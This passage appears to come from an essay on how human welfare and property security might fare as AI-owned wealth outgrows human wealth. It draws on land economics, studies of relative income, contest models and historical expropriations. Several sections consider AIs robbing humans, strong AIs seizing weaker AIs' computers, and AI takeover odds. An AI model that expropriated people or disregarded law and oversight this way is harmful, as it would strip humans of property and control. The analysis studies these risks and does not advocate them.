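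British farmland still lost nearly all of its share of national wealth. By Piketty's estimates, it was worth four to five years of national income in the early eighteenth century, or nearly two-thirds of national wealth. Today it is worth less than a tenth of a year's income, and less than 2% of national wealth. In the formula for the human share, a growth gap of only about 1.5 percentage points a year is enough to produce a fall of that size over three centuries. Real national income grew more than a hundredfold over the same period, so the land probably did not lose value in absolute terms.

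Landowners did well for about a century after industrialisation began, as growing towns needed food, coal and building land, and rents rose. David Cannadine, in *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990), places the turning point around 1880. Railways and steamships were bringing in cheap American grain, and farm rents fell by roughly a quarter between the late 1870s and the mid-1890s, and by more in wheat-growing counties. Estimates based on W. D. Rubinstein's research on the estates of the very rich suggest that landowners made up nearly nine in ten British millionaires between 1809 and 1879, but about a third between 1880 and 1914.

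Some British landowners had moved into the new economy early. The Duke of Bridgewater built a canal in the 1760s to carry coal from his mines to Manchester, and the Marquess of Bute built docks at Cardiff. The Grosvenor family owned fields on which London expanded, and it is still among the richest in Britain. But the seventh Duke of Devonshire put a large part of his fortune into steel and shipbuilding at Barrow-in-Furness and lost heavily when those businesses slumped.

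*Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism* (Matthias Doepke and Fabrizio Zilibotti, 2008) offers one explanation of why landowners were left behind. Craftsmen and merchants earned little when young and more with experience, so they had reason to teach their children patience and hard work. Landowners lived on steady rents and taught their children to enjoy leisure. When industry began to reward saving, and borrowing was difficult, the patient middle class had the money and the habits to build factories. Other explanations fit the same history. But if this one is right, anyone who expects humans to live on dividends for centuries should worry, because humans would be in the landowners' position.

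The comparison with Victorian landowners fails in several ways, most of which favour humans. Landowners held one kind of asset, and much of its decline came from cheap foreign competition. Humans now own every kind of asset, including the AI companies, though many households own little except a house. Landowners also did not own the industrialists and workers whose wealth grew relative to theirs. Industrialists kept their profits and workers kept their wages, and Finnveden argues in his comment that the shift in relative wealth could not have happened without those wages. By contrast, an AI that works for its owner adds to human wealth.

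British landowners lost their position through tax as well as dilution. Parliament set a top rate of 8% on inherited estates in 1894 and had raised it to 40% by 1919. The landowners had more time to respond than humans might. At a growth gap of 1.5 points a year, an owner who starts with 99% of all wealth still has half of it after three centuries, long enough for many generations to notice the decline and change their investments. At a gap of 30 points, the same fall takes about 15 years.

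## Whether a small share lowers human welfare

If human wealth grew 250-fold while AI-owned wealth grew much faster, people could buy far more food, medicine and machinery, because the supply of these *reproducible goods* can grow with the economy. But they could not all buy larger gardens, because the amount of land on Earth would be the same and they would be bidding for it against much richer AIs. They might also enjoy what they had less if they compared it with what AIs had. Either effect could make people worse off even as their measured wealth rose.

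### Bidding for land

Suppose an island has 100 building plots to rent, and every human and AI spends the same fraction of income on rent. If the human share of total income falls from 99% to 1%, humans go from renting 99 plots to renting one. This happens even if their income has risen 250-fold, because total income has then risen about 25,000-fold and the rent of a plot has risen with it. Land is a *fixed-supply good*, one whose quantity cannot grow, and the amount of such a good that humans can buy rises and falls with their share of total income.

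More generally, let everyone spend a fraction f of income on fixed-supply goods and the rest on reproducible goods, whose prices stay the same. As before, human wealth grows at the rate h and AI-owned wealth at the rate a, and each group's income grows in step with its wealth. Once the human share is small, total income grows at almost exactly the rate a, and so does the price of fixed-supply goods. The quantity of them that humans can afford therefore grows at h − a, which is negative when AI wealth grows faster. The quantity of reproducible goods they can afford grows at h. If each kind of good counts towards welfare in proportion to what people spend on it, then

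growth of human welfare = (1 − f) × h + f × (h − a) = h − f × a.

If the growth rates are 30% and 35% a year and f is 5%, human welfare grows at 30 − (0.05 × 35) = 28.25% a year. The table shows other cases.

| Fraction of income spent on fixed-supply goods | Welfare growth when human wealth grows at 30% and AI wealth at 35% | Human 3%, AI 8% | Human 5%, AI 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.25% | 2.6% | 3.25% |
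| 50% | 12.5% | −1% | −12.5% |
| 100% | −5% | −5% | −30% |

How the human share changes depends only on the gap between the two growth rates, but human welfare also depends on their ratio. Welfare falls when f exceeds h/a, which is 86% when the rates are 30% and 35%, 37.5% when they are 3% and 8%, and 14% when they are 5% and 35%. If f is 100%, everything that anyone buys is in fixed supply, so growth in money terms is only a rise in prices, and human welfare depends only on the human share.

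AI owners cause only part of this loss. If everyone's income grew at 30% and f were 50%, welfare would grow at only 15% because people would bid against one another for land. The faster growth of AI wealth lowers welfare growth by a further f times the growth gap, which is 2.5 points here.

### How much of income goes to fixed-supply goods

Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of world income at about 5%. The share was much higher in the distant past, and they see few signs that it is rising again. They presume it will reach 100% as technology approaches its limits and solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but think it may stay low for a long time first. In that case, humans would start in the top row of the table and end in the bottom row. With growth of 30% against 35%, their welfare would keep rising for most of the transition.

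The 5% figure excludes urban land, and including it would make the figure much higher. City land is expensive mainly because other people live and work nearby, and Trammell and Patel expect that to matter less in an automated economy. Land away from cities is cheap. By their figures, pasture in Montana costs about $920 an acre, so the $411,000 price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres. Very rich owners might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach, but they would have no use for ordinary family homes around Kansas City.

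At that price, a quarter of an acre costs $230. If AI wealth grew at 35% a year and the price of pasture rose at the same rate, the plot would cost $23,000 after about 13 years and $2.3 million after about 26. If human wealth grew at 30% a year, it would have multiplied about 2,700 times after those 26 years, and the plot would cost less than four times as large a share of a person's wealth as it does now. If human wealth grew at only 5%, that share would be about 2,700 times as large as it is now. Cheap land therefore gives some protection to people whose wealth grows almost as fast as AI wealth, but very little to people whose wealth grows much more slowly.

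AIs would also invent things, which could offset some of the competition for resources. *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2023) models a larger human population as leaving fewer natural resources per person but making more discoveries. When the model was fitted to data, the effect of discoveries was larger, so a larger population raised income per person in the long run. A population of AI researchers might help humans in the same way, by finding methods of growing food on less land or getting more work out of each unit of energy. But the finding is about average income in a population of similar people. If AIs used their discoveries mainly to make more AIs, average income could rise even as AIs outbid humans for resources.

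*Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) models humans and artificially intelligent agents (AIAs) as two populations that draw on the same fixed supply of land and energy. The title refers to Thomas Malthus, the economist who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until food runs short. Each population in the model grows or shrinks according to how much its members get. If the economy wastes nothing, a larger AI population leaves room for fewer humans. Human numbers could fall without a famine if enough couples decided that they could not afford the space for another child.

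The welfare formula also assumes that plenty of one good can make up for a shortage of another. With a growth gap of 5 points, the quantity of fixed-supply goods that humans can buy halves about every 14 years, even when f is 5% and measured welfare grows at 28%. That may not matter much for sea views, but no number of cars can make up for a lack of drinking water. People would avoid such shortages as long as machines could make necessities from things that remain plentiful, for example by desalinating seawater or growing vegetables in stacked trays under lamps. These methods save land and fresh water but use a lot of energy, and in the long run most of the energy within reach comes from the Sun.

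### A millionth of the sunlight

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If humans owned a millionth of that and divided it among 8.2 billion people, each person would have about 47 gigawatts, roughly the output of 47 large nuclear reactors. Only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light reaches Earth, according to Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by the research institute MIRI. That comes to about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, and a millionth of it, divided the same way, is only 21 watts per person.

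A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 97 watts, so 21 watts would not be enough even if she could live directly on sunlight. If crops turned 1% of the sunlight that fell on them into food, which is a generous assumption, each person would need nearly 10 kilowatts of sunlight, and humanity would need about 0.05% of all Earth's sunlight. A human share of one millionth would therefore starve nearly everyone if the total were Earth, although it would make everyone extremely rich if the total were the solar system.

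While technology improves, people can get more out of the same energy, so their absolute wealth can grow even if the supply of sunlight does not. Once both supply and efficiency stop rising, any amount of resources is also a share of a finite total. Ten kilowatts of sunlight per person, for example, comes to 0.05% of the sunlight on Earth for humanity as a whole. People who want to guarantee humans an amount and people who want to guarantee them a share could then disagree only about how large it should be.

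If AI owners moved most of their industry into space, the pressure on Earth would ease. The Sun emits about two billion times as much light as reaches Earth, so AIs that could build in space would have less reason to bid for farmland. Yudkowsky answers that being rich does not make anyone generous. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its income to leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77.18, and expects Arnault to say no.

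That is a good answer to people who count on charity, but a weaker one to people who can pay. If energy cost the same everywhere in the solar system and all owners spent the same fraction of income on it, humans with a millionth of all income could buy about 2,200 times as much sunlight as Earth receives. This assumes that AIs trade with humans and obey the law, which Yudkowsky does not expect, and that the AI economy has already spread through space. Until AIs can build cheaply elsewhere, they will have to use Earth's land, water and air. Competition for these could be fiercest in the years just before industry moves off the planet.

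### People who already own land

In the island example, everyone is a tenant who bids again each year, but a woman who owns her house and garden doesn't have to outbid anybody to stay there. A quarter-acre plot receives well over 100 kilowatts of sunlight, averaged over day and night, which is thousands of times the 21 watts in the example above. If the price of land rises, she can't buy more, but she keeps what she has.

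Keeping their land and other natural resources would also limit how far humans' share could fall. If humans own all natural resources and never sell any, they receive at least 5% of all income when resources earn 5%, however fast AI-owned machinery multiplies, and all of it when resources earn 100%. The outcome in the bottom row of the table is therefore possible only if humans sell their resources, lose them, or let AIs claim new ones in space.

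Many landowners would want to sell. If an AI could earn ten times as much from a field as the farmer who owns it, it would offer her far more than the field is worth to her. She may be right to accept, but her grandchildren would not be able to buy the field back. For this reason, some writers would reserve part of the world's physical resources for humans. People who rent and children who inherit nothing would have to pay the market price in any case.

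An owner who refuses every offer can still lose her land to taxes. Trammell and Patel explain that economists like to tax land because the tax doesn't reduce the amount of land and landlords can't move land abroad. The tax can't exceed what the most profitable user could earn from the land, or nobody would want to own it, but a tax below that limit can still be more than other owners can pay. If a government taxed a flat with room for several hundred server racks on what it could earn as a data centre, the person living there would owe nearly the full rent of a data centre. The tax wouldn't have to be aimed at her, since many governments already tax property on its market value.

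She might be able to pay if she also owned shares, because their value would rise with the economy. That would depend on how well their growth kept up with the tax. Suppose she has savings of $1 million that grow at 30% a year, and a land tax bill of $1,000 that grows at 35% because land prices follow AI wealth. After about 114 years, the bill would equal the yearly growth of her savings. If her savings grew at 5%, that would take about 13 years. In practice she would reach that point sooner, because paying the tax would slow the growth of her savings.

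Something similar happened in California in the 1970s, when rapidly rising house prices pushed up tax bills and many owners, particularly retired people, feared having to sell their homes. In 1978, homeowners had enough votes to pass Proposition 13, which limited the tax to about 1% of a home's value and increases in the taxed value to 2% a year until the owner sold. A government could also let owners postpone the tax until they died, or pay the revenue out to humans, in which case AI landowners would be supporting them.

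### Goods that depend on other people

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch used the term *positional goods* for a wider group of things that growth cannot provide for everyone. Some are physically scarce, like a quiet cottage in the country, and others are scarce for social reasons. Only a few people can hold a country's most senior jobs, however rich it becomes, and a degree impresses employers less when everybody has one. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which one person can see better by standing on tiptoe, but nobody can if they all do it.

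AIs would compete with humans for only some of these. They might want the land under the cottage or the time of the best human lawyers. Humans would keep all the human chess titles and Olympic marathon medals unless they changed the rules to let AIs compete. Therefore, only spending on scarce things that AIs also want matters in the welfare formula. That part of spending is smaller if AIs' tastes differ from ours, as Hanson noted about sea views.

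People may also be less satisfied with ordinary goods when others have more. Suppose a person's satisfaction depends on

her income / (other people's income)^c,

where c measures how much she cares about comparison. If c is 0, she cares only about what she has. If c is 1, she cares only about the ratio, and an equal rise in everyone's income does nothing for her. What counts as her welfare then grows at

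h − c × (growth rate of the income she compares hers with).

This has the same form as the formula for land. If people compared themselves with AIs, c would matter as much as f. With growth of 30% against 35%, a c of one third would reduce welfare growth to about 18% a year, and a c of 1 would make welfare fall by 5% a year. If people compared themselves only with other humans, their welfare would grow at (1 − c) × h on average, which is never negative for a c between 0 and 1, whatever AIs earned. We therefore need evidence on both how strongly people compare themselves with others and whom they compare themselves with.

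### What people say they prefer

In a study published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between imaginary societies. In one question, a person could earn $50,000 where others earned $25,000, or $100,000 where others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both societies. Under the formula above, a person should choose the smaller income only if her c is more than one third. On average, 48% of respondents chose the society where they had less but ranked higher, according to *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption*, a later study that built on this work.

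The answers differed greatly between goods. Relative standing mattered most to people for physical attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least for vacation time. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa* quotes a 2005 survey by Solnick and Hemenway in which health and safety were among the goods where people cared least about having more than others. If a cure for cancer is worth nearly as much to a patient whether or not somebody else has a better one, then much of what a growing economy could give people would keep its value even if humanity's share of wealth were small.

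However, survey respondents don't have to live with their answers. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on how researchers set up the questions and on how much respondents know, and that people's actual choices show an interest in real income. Migration fits this criticism, since many people move from poor countries to rich ones, where they earn much more than before but rank far lower. They may still compare themselves with people at home, though, so their choice doesn't prove that they are indifferent to rank.

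### Neighbours, colleagues and tax records

Luttmer's *Neighbors as Negatives* (2004) used an American survey that asked about 10,000 people in 1987–88, and again in 1992–94, to rate their happiness from 1 to 7. It matched their answers to average earnings in their local area, which typically had about 150,000 inhabitants. In the simplest calculation, doubling a person's household income went with a rise of about 0.14 points in happiness, and doubling average local income went with a fall of the same size. That would put c at about 1. However, a more careful estimate of the effect of own income was about three times as large as his main one, and larger than the effect of neighbours' earnings. On that estimate, people gain when everyone's income rises by the same percentage.

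A boom that raised local wages might bring problems of its own. So in most of his analysis, Luttmer replaced actual local earnings with predictions based on each area's mix of jobs in 1990 and what those jobs paid in the rest of the country. Happy people might also prefer poorer places, so he followed the same people between the two interviews. The effect stayed about as large but was less certain statistically, and for those who had not moved, the data were too limited to support a conclusion.

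He also checked whether people in richer areas merely used the word "happy" differently. People in these areas worried more often about paying their bills and argued more with their spouses about money, but he found no link with self-reported health. Higher housing costs did not seem to explain the result either, because rising house prices affect renters and homeowners in opposite ways, yet the two groups showed no difference. This suggests that comparison can make people less happy even where higher prices don't make them worse off.

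Later studies with larger samples give mixed results. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) used data from the polling company Gallup to separate four ways in which other people's income might matter: through public goods, the cost of living, what people expect to earn in future, and direct comparison. Well-being was higher where close neighbors were richer, and lower where people across the wider region were richer. *Reference Income & Well-Being*, an unsigned analysis that no journal has reviewed, covers 2.1 million Gallup interviews from 2008 to 2017 and found small effects. On a scale from 0 to 10, middle earners rated their lives 0.13 points lower in the richest tenth of counties than in the poorest tenth. Low earners, who would seem to have the most to envy, rated theirs 0.06 points higher, and high earners' ratings hardly differed.

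Experiments give stronger evidence that comparison itself does harm, because they change what people know without changing their incomes. In an experiment published in 2012, David Card, Alexandre Mas, Enrico Moretti and Emmanuel Saez told a randomly chosen group of University of California staff about a newspaper's website that listed the salaries of the state's public employees, then surveyed both this group and other staff. Among people who earned less than the median for their department and occupation, those who knew about the site were less satisfied with their pay and jobs and more likely to plan to look for another job. Knowing about the site did not make people above the median more satisfied. A person's rank in pay mattered more than the size of the difference in pay.

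Something similar happened on a national scale in Norway in 2001, when tax records that had long been public became easy to search online and people could look up what their neighbours earned. Ricardo Perez-Truglia compared surveys from 1985 to 2013 and reported in 2020 that the change had widened the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians by 29%, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%. The website didn't change anyone's income, so the effect came from people being able to see each other's incomes.

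Money may also matter apart from rank. Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers (2023) reanalysed reports from 33,391 working Americans who had recorded how they felt at many moments of the day. For most of them, each doubling of income went with about the same rise in happiness. Among the unhappiest fifth, happiness stopped rising at around $100,000 a year. A 250-fold increase is about eight doublings, which by this pattern would make a large difference. But Americans with higher incomes also rank higher, and comparing people within one country cannot separate the effect of income from the effect of rank. Luttmer cites the economist Richard Easterlin, who found that richer people are happier than poorer ones in the same country but that average happiness does not seem to rise as the country grows richer. Others have since disputed this, and Luttmer points out that the same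 result could appear if people raised their standard for calling themselves happy.

### Whether people would compare themselves with AIs

All of these studies concern people who compare themselves with other people, usually similar ones. Luttmer split neighbours by whether they had a college degree. People in each group seemed less happy when others in their own group earned more, but the other group's earnings made almost no difference to them. The samples were too small for him to be sure of this. He also found that neighbours' earnings mattered more to people who often socialised with their neighbours. He cites a German study by Ada Ferrer-i-Carbonell in which people were less satisfied when others of similar age and education in their half of the country earned more. The California experiment compared staff in the same department and occupation.

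Few people today feel poorer because a large company has more cash than they do, although the company is a legal owner too. People would probably take as little notice of AI wealth if it looked like company wealth. Unlike a rich neighbour, an AI that owns a billion dollars' worth of data centres has no house, no car and no children at a better school. People would notice its wealth more if AIs worked beside them, lived among them in human-like bodies, or posted pictures of an enviable life.

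Thompson argues in Stratechery that technology has already made people feel worse off by changing whom they compare themselves with. As a child in a small town in Wisconsin, he felt privileged to take his first flight at about ten, because many of his friends had never flown. Now anyone with a phone can see strangers on private jets. He suggests, half in jest, that it would help if rich people settled other galaxies, since nobody on Earth would have to look at them. The Norwegian evidence supports him on the importance of visibility. It also suggests that humans could avoid some of the harm if AI owners lived and spent their money out of sight.

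Even if people compared themselves with AIs, the harm might not keep growing as AIs got richer. If rank matters more than the size of the gap, as it did in California, humans would suffer when AIs first overtook them but lose little more as AI wealth went from ten times theirs to ten thousand times. The formula with c has no such limit, so it probably exaggerates the harm from a very large gap.

Some philosophers and economists would not count this harm. Frankfurt thought people need enough, not as much as others, and regarded such comparisons as a distraction. The economist Martin Feldstein called people who feel worse off because the rich get richer "spiteful egalitarians". But people who are unhappy for a bad reason are still unhappy. A better reason to give comparison less weight here is that a falling human share leaves most of the comparisons people make unchanged. If AI wealth outgrows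 every human's wealth, a woman is still as rich or poor compared with her sister or her neighbor as she was before, unless wealth also shifts among humans.

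## Whether a small share makes human property less secure

The welfare formulas above assume that people keep what they own. A falling human share of wealth makes this less likely in one way and more likely in another. Humans who own 1% of everything can spend far less on guards, lawyers and weapons than the owners of the other 99%. But AI owners would also gain far less from robbing them, relative to what they already have, than if humans owned a larger share.

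### Fighting from a weak position

Economists describe wars, lawsuits, lobbying and theft with the same tool, a *contest function*. If side A spends a on the struggle and side B spends b, the standard version is

A's chance of winning = a^m / (a^m + b^m).

The exponent m measures how decisive an advantage in spending is. Suppose A spends 1 and B spends 9. A wins one time in four if m is 0.5, one time in ten if m is 1, and about one time in 730 if m is 3. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, add a term for built-in advantages such as better technology or favourable terrain. They point out that the formula also matters in peacetime, because what each side could expect from a fight affects what it can demand in a settlement.

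A built-in advantage can help the poorer side. Suppose a woman sues an AI that has taken her land, and the AI spends 99 times as much on the case as she does. If m is 1 and the court can't tell good arguments from bad ones, she wins 1% of the time. If the court is better at finding the truth, so that a dollar spent on a true claim counts as much as $99 spent on a false one, she wins half the time. Without that advantage, she would have to match the AI's spending to get the same odds.

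Poorer sides also tend to fight harder. The economist Hirshleifer (1991) argued in *The Paradox of Power* that this often helps them gain on richer opponents, and used the idea to explain why governments redistribute income from rich to poor. In his model, which Heley (2022) sets out step by step in *The Paradox of Power*, each side divides its resources between producing and fighting. Everything produced goes into a common pool, and the fight decides how the sides split it.

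Suppose humans have 1 unit of resources and AI owners have 99, each unit used for production yields one unit of goods, and m is 1. Humans do best to put their whole unit into fighting, since most of what they could produce would go to the AI owners anyway. The AI owners do best to spend 9 units on fighting and use the other 90 to produce 90 units of goods. Spending more on fighting would win them a larger share of the goods but leave fewer goods to divide. Humans do a tenth of the fighting, so they get a tenth of the goods, or 9 units, although they started with only 1% of the resources.

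If m is 4 instead, the AI owners need to spend only about 3.3 units. Humans then get about 0.8 units, which is less than 1% of the pool and less than they started with. Hirshleifer found that the richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough, which in this example means m is above 3. Better weapons have a similar effect. With m back at 1, humans roughly break even if each unit the AI owners spend on fighting counts as much as 100 human units. If it counts as much as 10,000, humans lose about nine-tenths of what they had. Since AIs would probably design the best weapons, the cases where humans lose are more likely than the one where they gain.

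The model also treats defeat as a smaller income, though it could mean death. *The paradox of power revisited* (Cruz and Torrens, 2019) models conflict at two levels and finds that the paradox holds when members of a group fight over its resources, but not when groups fight each other. Humans would therefore be better placed as a faction within a society that includes AIs than as a separate group facing them.

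Surrender might leave humans with something. Under the formula above, a side that spends nothing loses everything to an opponent that spends anything at all. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, thought this too harsh for conflicts in which the loser can hide or the victor gets tired and has poor information. He proposed a formula that uses the difference in spending:

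A's share = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (b − a))).

In his example, k, which measures decisiveness, is 0.04, and two sides fight over a prize worth 400 to the first and 100 to the second. The first side spends about 66 and the second spends nothing, but the second still keeps 6.7% of the prize because it is hard to find and carry off all the spoils. AIs that could watch everywhere and never got tired would find this easier, so humans who didn't fight might keep very little.

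Under the difference formula, it is also possible for neither side to arm and for peace to hold. With k at 0.04, this happens if the prize is worth no more than 100 to each side. The amount an attacker could gain by taking human property therefore matters as much as humans' ability to resist.

### What a thief would gain

If AI owners together rob humans, the resulting loss of trust among owners can reduce their wealth by more than they take. Let s be the human share of all wealth and d the fraction by which the loss of trust lowers the value of everything. AI owners start with 1 − s of the original total and end with 1 − d, so they gain only if d is smaller than s. If humans hold a millionth of all wealth, the robbery leaves AI owners poorer if everything loses more than a millionth of its value.

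Nobody knows how large d would be in an economy of AIs. A study of Northern Ireland, cited by Skaperdas and Vaidya, gives a rough idea of how much insecurity lowers property values. It found that peace raised average house prices by 1.3 to 3.5%, and by 5.9 to 16.6% in Belfast, where there had been more violence. Confiscation might have a larger or smaller effect than violence. But even a 1.3% loss would make it unprofitable for AI owners as a group to rob humans who held 1% of all wealth.

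If a single AI owns a share w of all wealth and takes all human property for itself, it gains as long as d is less than s / (w + s).

| Thief's wealth compared with all human wealth | Gain before any loss of trust | Loss of trust that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100% | 50% |
| 10 times | 10% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 999,999 times (all AI owners, with humans at a millionth) | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |

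Suppose humans hold a millionth of all wealth, and so does one AI. If the AI takes everything the humans own, and the theft lowers the value of all property by 0.01%, the AI still nearly doubles its wealth. The other owners together lose about a hundred times what it took, so they would have good reason to stop it, but each would prefer that somebody else pay for the police. A tiny human share therefore protects people from AI owners as a group, but it protects them from individual AIs only if AI owners police one another.

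Human property can also become a more valuable target while its share of total wealth falls. If human wealth grows 250-fold and the cost of a robbery stays the same, the robbery becomes much more attractive to an AI that always wants more. The type of property matters too. Skaperdas and Vaidya present a model in which two groups contest land with insecure titles. When world markets set the price of what the land produces, each group's spending on arms rises in proportion to that price. They cite evidence from Colombia, where a 137% rise in the oil price between 1998 and 2005 led to an extra 14% increase in paramilitary attacks in the average oil-producing municipality. Holding on to land would protect humans from rising rents, but the land would also become more worth stealing as AI owners bid up its price.

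### Whether AI owners would police one another

Assadi's case for AI property rights depends on AI owners objecting when others rob humans. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for AXRP, doubted that working AIs would object if only those who produce nothing lost their property. Assadi replied that they would object because they expect to become obsolete themselves.

That reply requires AIs to become obsolete. Filan suggested that engineers could design AIs to be easy to upgrade, and so useful indefinitely, while human brains did not evolve to take upgrades. Assadi asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan also thought that progress might end once engineers had found the most efficient possible AI. Assadi answered that fashions and ways of organising companies would keep changing, so an AI that was perfect for one craze might be useless for the next. These replies are speculative, but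 Filan agreed that AIs would probably continue to become obsolete long after humans had.

He also raised a case in which the strongest AIs might gain by robbing weaker AIs as well as humans. The strongest AIs do 60% of the work, weaker ones do 40%, and humans do none. If the weaker AIs threaten to strike over the treatment of humans, the strongest could seize their computers and run more copies of themselves. An army that conquered Alaska could not replace the Alaskans with copies of its own citizens. Assadi answered that computers are easier to wreck than land. AIs that expected to lose their data centre could destroy it first, leaving nothing to steal. And if some jobs suit small, cheap models, the victors would have to build those models again. Filan thought that owners would protect valuable computers better, and the two left the question open.

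The treatment of animals is evidence against Assadi's argument. Filan argued that if fear of setting a precedent were a strong motive, people would stop killing pigs in the hope that AIs would later spare people. Assadi said that most people have never thought about this, and that pigs do not keep any bargain. But Filan observed that people who work on AI risk have thought about it, and most of them are not vegetarians.

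Filan's most serious worry was that one seizure could lead to others. If each AI has a 0.5% chance of trying to take human property, the chance that at least one of 140 independent AIs tries is about half, and among 1,000 it is over 99%. The first theft reduces other owners' trust in property, and once that trust is gone, the next thief has less to lose. Assadi found this concerning, but suggested that AIs might stop one another from stealing because theft undermines the system they all depend on.

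Ordinary crime gives this some support. People steal from shops every day without property rights collapsing, because others expect the police and courts to respond. An unpunished theft damages trust more than a punished one. But police can restrain only those weaker than the force they can assemble. When Assadi said on AXRP that the United States should have stopped settlers from taking Cherokee land, Filan replied that it could hardly have policed its own president, Andrew Jackson.

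### Whether kindness would be cheap enough

AIs might also spare humans because they care about them a little, and the smaller the human share, the less AIs would give up by doing so. Yudkowsky's essay on the Sun argues that needing only a small sacrifice would not be enough to protect humans, because an AI that wanted only more energy would keep even the sliver of sunlight that reaches Earth, just as a billionaire would refuse a stranger who asked for $77.

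Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argued in comments on LessWrong in 2023 that people care slightly about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures can do nothing for them, and that AIs might well do the same. Almost any amount of concern would be enough, because an AI that gave a billionth of its energy to letting humans live as they liked would be giving about twice the energy in the sunlight that reaches Earth. Christiano does not think this makes an AI takeover safe, because many people could die in the struggle. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), he put the chance of a takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans would die in one at 11%, which implies that a takeover would leave most people alive about half the time.

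Yudkowsky's billionaire example is consistent with either view. Bernard Arnault would refuse most strangers who asked him for money, but his family gave €10 million to a French food charity in 2023. Rich people spend small fractions of their wealth on others, though they choose who gets it. The dispute is therefore about whether AIs would care about humans even slightly, and whether they would care about what humans actually want. Training on human writing might produce such concern, since that writing often expresses sympathy for the weak. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI with some taste for human company could probably make something that satisfied that taste better than real humans do.

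Even if Christiano is right, slight concern protects people only when sparing them requires little sacrifice. Many people care a little about cows, but farmers still slaughter about 300 million cattle a year because people want beef. As long as AI industry depends on Earth's land and energy, leaving the planet to humans would require AI owners to give up a large part of what they have. Slight concern would also be more likely to save people's lives than their investments, because an AI could keep every human comfortable on a small allowance and take everything else they owned.

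### What happened to weaker owners

Assadi responds to historical comparisons by arguing that stronger societies seldom take everything from weaker ones, and that doing so is often a mistake. One of his main examples is the removal of the Cherokees. Thomas Jefferson's government encouraged them to take up modern farming so they would need less land and could give up the rest. Andrew Jackson then broke the treaties and forced them west. Assadi blames racism and a lack of police to keep settlers out. He argues that the betrayal did the United States more harm than good, because other tribes stopped trusting its promises and later wars became worse.

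Historians distinguish less sharply between the two presidents. In 1802 Jefferson's government promised Georgia that it would end Indian land titles in the state once it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms. The next year Jefferson wrote privately that he would be glad to see leading Indians run into debt, because they would then sell land to pay it off. Anthony Wallace, in *Jefferson and the Indians* (1999), treats Jefferson's policy as preparing the way for removal.

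The Cherokees had done most of what Jefferson asked. By the late 1820s they had farms, a newspaper and a written constitution modelled on the American one. Georgia nevertheless claimed their territory, barred them from testifying against whites in its courts, and gave their land to its own citizens by lottery. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force there, but Georgia ignored the ruling and Jackson did not enforce it. In 1838 the army drove out about 16,000 people, and the usual estimate is that 4,000 died.

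Assadi is probably right that removal was expensive for the country. The Seminoles' resistance in Florida alone led to a seven-year war. But Claudio Saunt shows in *Unworthy Republic* (2020) that southern planters wanted the land for cotton and that northern investors put up money to buy it. The planters and investors kept the profits, while taxpayers and soldiers bore much of the burden. As in the example of the single AI above, those who stole the land gained even though the country as a whole lost. White landowners also showed little sign of fearing that their own land would be taken next. They saw a clear boundary between Indians and themselves, and kept buying and planting.

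Owning land under the same property system as their white neighbours did not protect the nearby Creeks, whom the courts and officials were unwilling to help. This weakens one possible defence of Assadi, that the Cherokees held their land as a nation under their own laws, outside that system. An 1832 treaty let heads of Creek families claim individual plots in Alabama that they could keep or sell. Mary Young's *Redskins, Ruffleshirts, and Rednecks* (1961) describes how speculators then got much of the land by fraud, for example by paying impostors to sign it away in the owners' names.

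Assadi accepts that total expropriation was probably profitable in Tasmania. He argues that the technological gap was enormous, that Tasmanians had never shared a legal system with the British, and that negotiation was impossible because they had no authorities to negotiate with. The last claim is doubtful, because in the early 1830s the colonial government sent George Augustus Robinson to talk to the surviving groups, and he persuaded most of them to leave. Henry Reynolds argues in *Fate of a Free People* (1995) that they agreed to go in return for promises the government then broke. In 1846 some survivors petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had given up their country under an agreement with the governor.

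The government sent about 200 people to Flinders Island, where most died, largely of disease, and only 47 were left in 1847. Tasmania's Aboriginal community today descends from a few survivors, mainly women who had lived with seal hunters. Colonial law formally protected the Tasmanians, but the settlers wanted grassland for their sheep, and nobody with the power to stop them was willing to do so. Around 1830 the governor had picture boards made that showed him hanging a settler for killing an Aboriginal man, but the colony hardly ever put a settler on trial for such a killing.

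British India supports Assadi better. In the 1840s and 1850s, Governor-General Dalhousie annexed several princely states, in some cases because the ruler had left no natural heir. Many people in two of them, Jhansi and Awadh, joined the rebellion of 1857. The next year Queen Victoria promised to annex no more territory, and Thomas Metcalf describes in *The Aftermath of Revolt* (1964) how the British then treated princes and great landlords as allies. Over 500 princes still ruled about two-fifths of the subcontinent in 1947. Taking property had frightened other owners and done the British serious harm, as Assadi would predict. But the princes also helped the British rule cheaply, which idle human shareholders would not do for AIs.

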